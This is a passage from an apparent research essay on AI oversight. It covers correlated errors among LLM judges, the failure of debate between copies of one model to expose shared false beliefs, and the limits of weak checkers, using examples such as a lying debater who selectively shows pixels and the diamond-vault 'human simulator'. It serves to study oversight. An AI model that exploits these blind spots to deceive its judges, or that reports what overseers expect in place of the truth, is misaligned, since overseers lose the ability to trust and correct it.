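independent judges. For ten judges the formula gives 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth 4.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between two AI systems, the judges seemed to show that one was significantly better, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for shared errors. They recommend measuring these errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

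Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when run at higher effort, and each vendor's more expensive versions had the same problem. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the people who supplied the reference answers.

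Correlated errors are a particular problem for debate because the two debaters are usually copies of one model. A debater can expose an opponent's false claim only if it doesn't believe the claim too. If both copies learned from the same textbook that a dangerous drug is safe, neither will challenge the claim, and the judge will probably never find out that it is open to dispute. A more capable pair trained on the same textbook would miss the error too.

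### What is left of the argument

The third premise is usually true, but it matters little if the producer can pass on what it knows in a form that others can check. The first premise holds for a checker that has to rule on everything. A checker that can refuse whatever it can't confirm doesn't have to recognise every error, though refusal may be unacceptable where people badly need an answer.

The second premise holds in a narrower form. Certificates and debate show that a weak checker can recognise many errors in calculations it could not have done itself. The remaining cases are errors that no debater can locate or that all the debaters share, and facts for which neither side can offer evidence the checker can verify. In these cases, a more capable checker would help only if it had the missing fact or could work it out.

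Some facts can't be worked out at all. Irving and colleagues note that there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The pixels in their experiment helped the judge because the liar could choose which parts of the picture to show but couldn't fake them. In the diamond vault, one debater might say that a thief has taken the diamond and the other that it is still there. If the judge has only the camera footage, he is likely to side with the story that fits it better, which is how the human simulator arrives at its answers.

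A debater could still suggest a check, such as weighing the pedestal, and the judge could reasonably distrust an opponent who objected. But someone would have to go to the vault and weigh the pedestal, and even a more capable judge would need that measurement.
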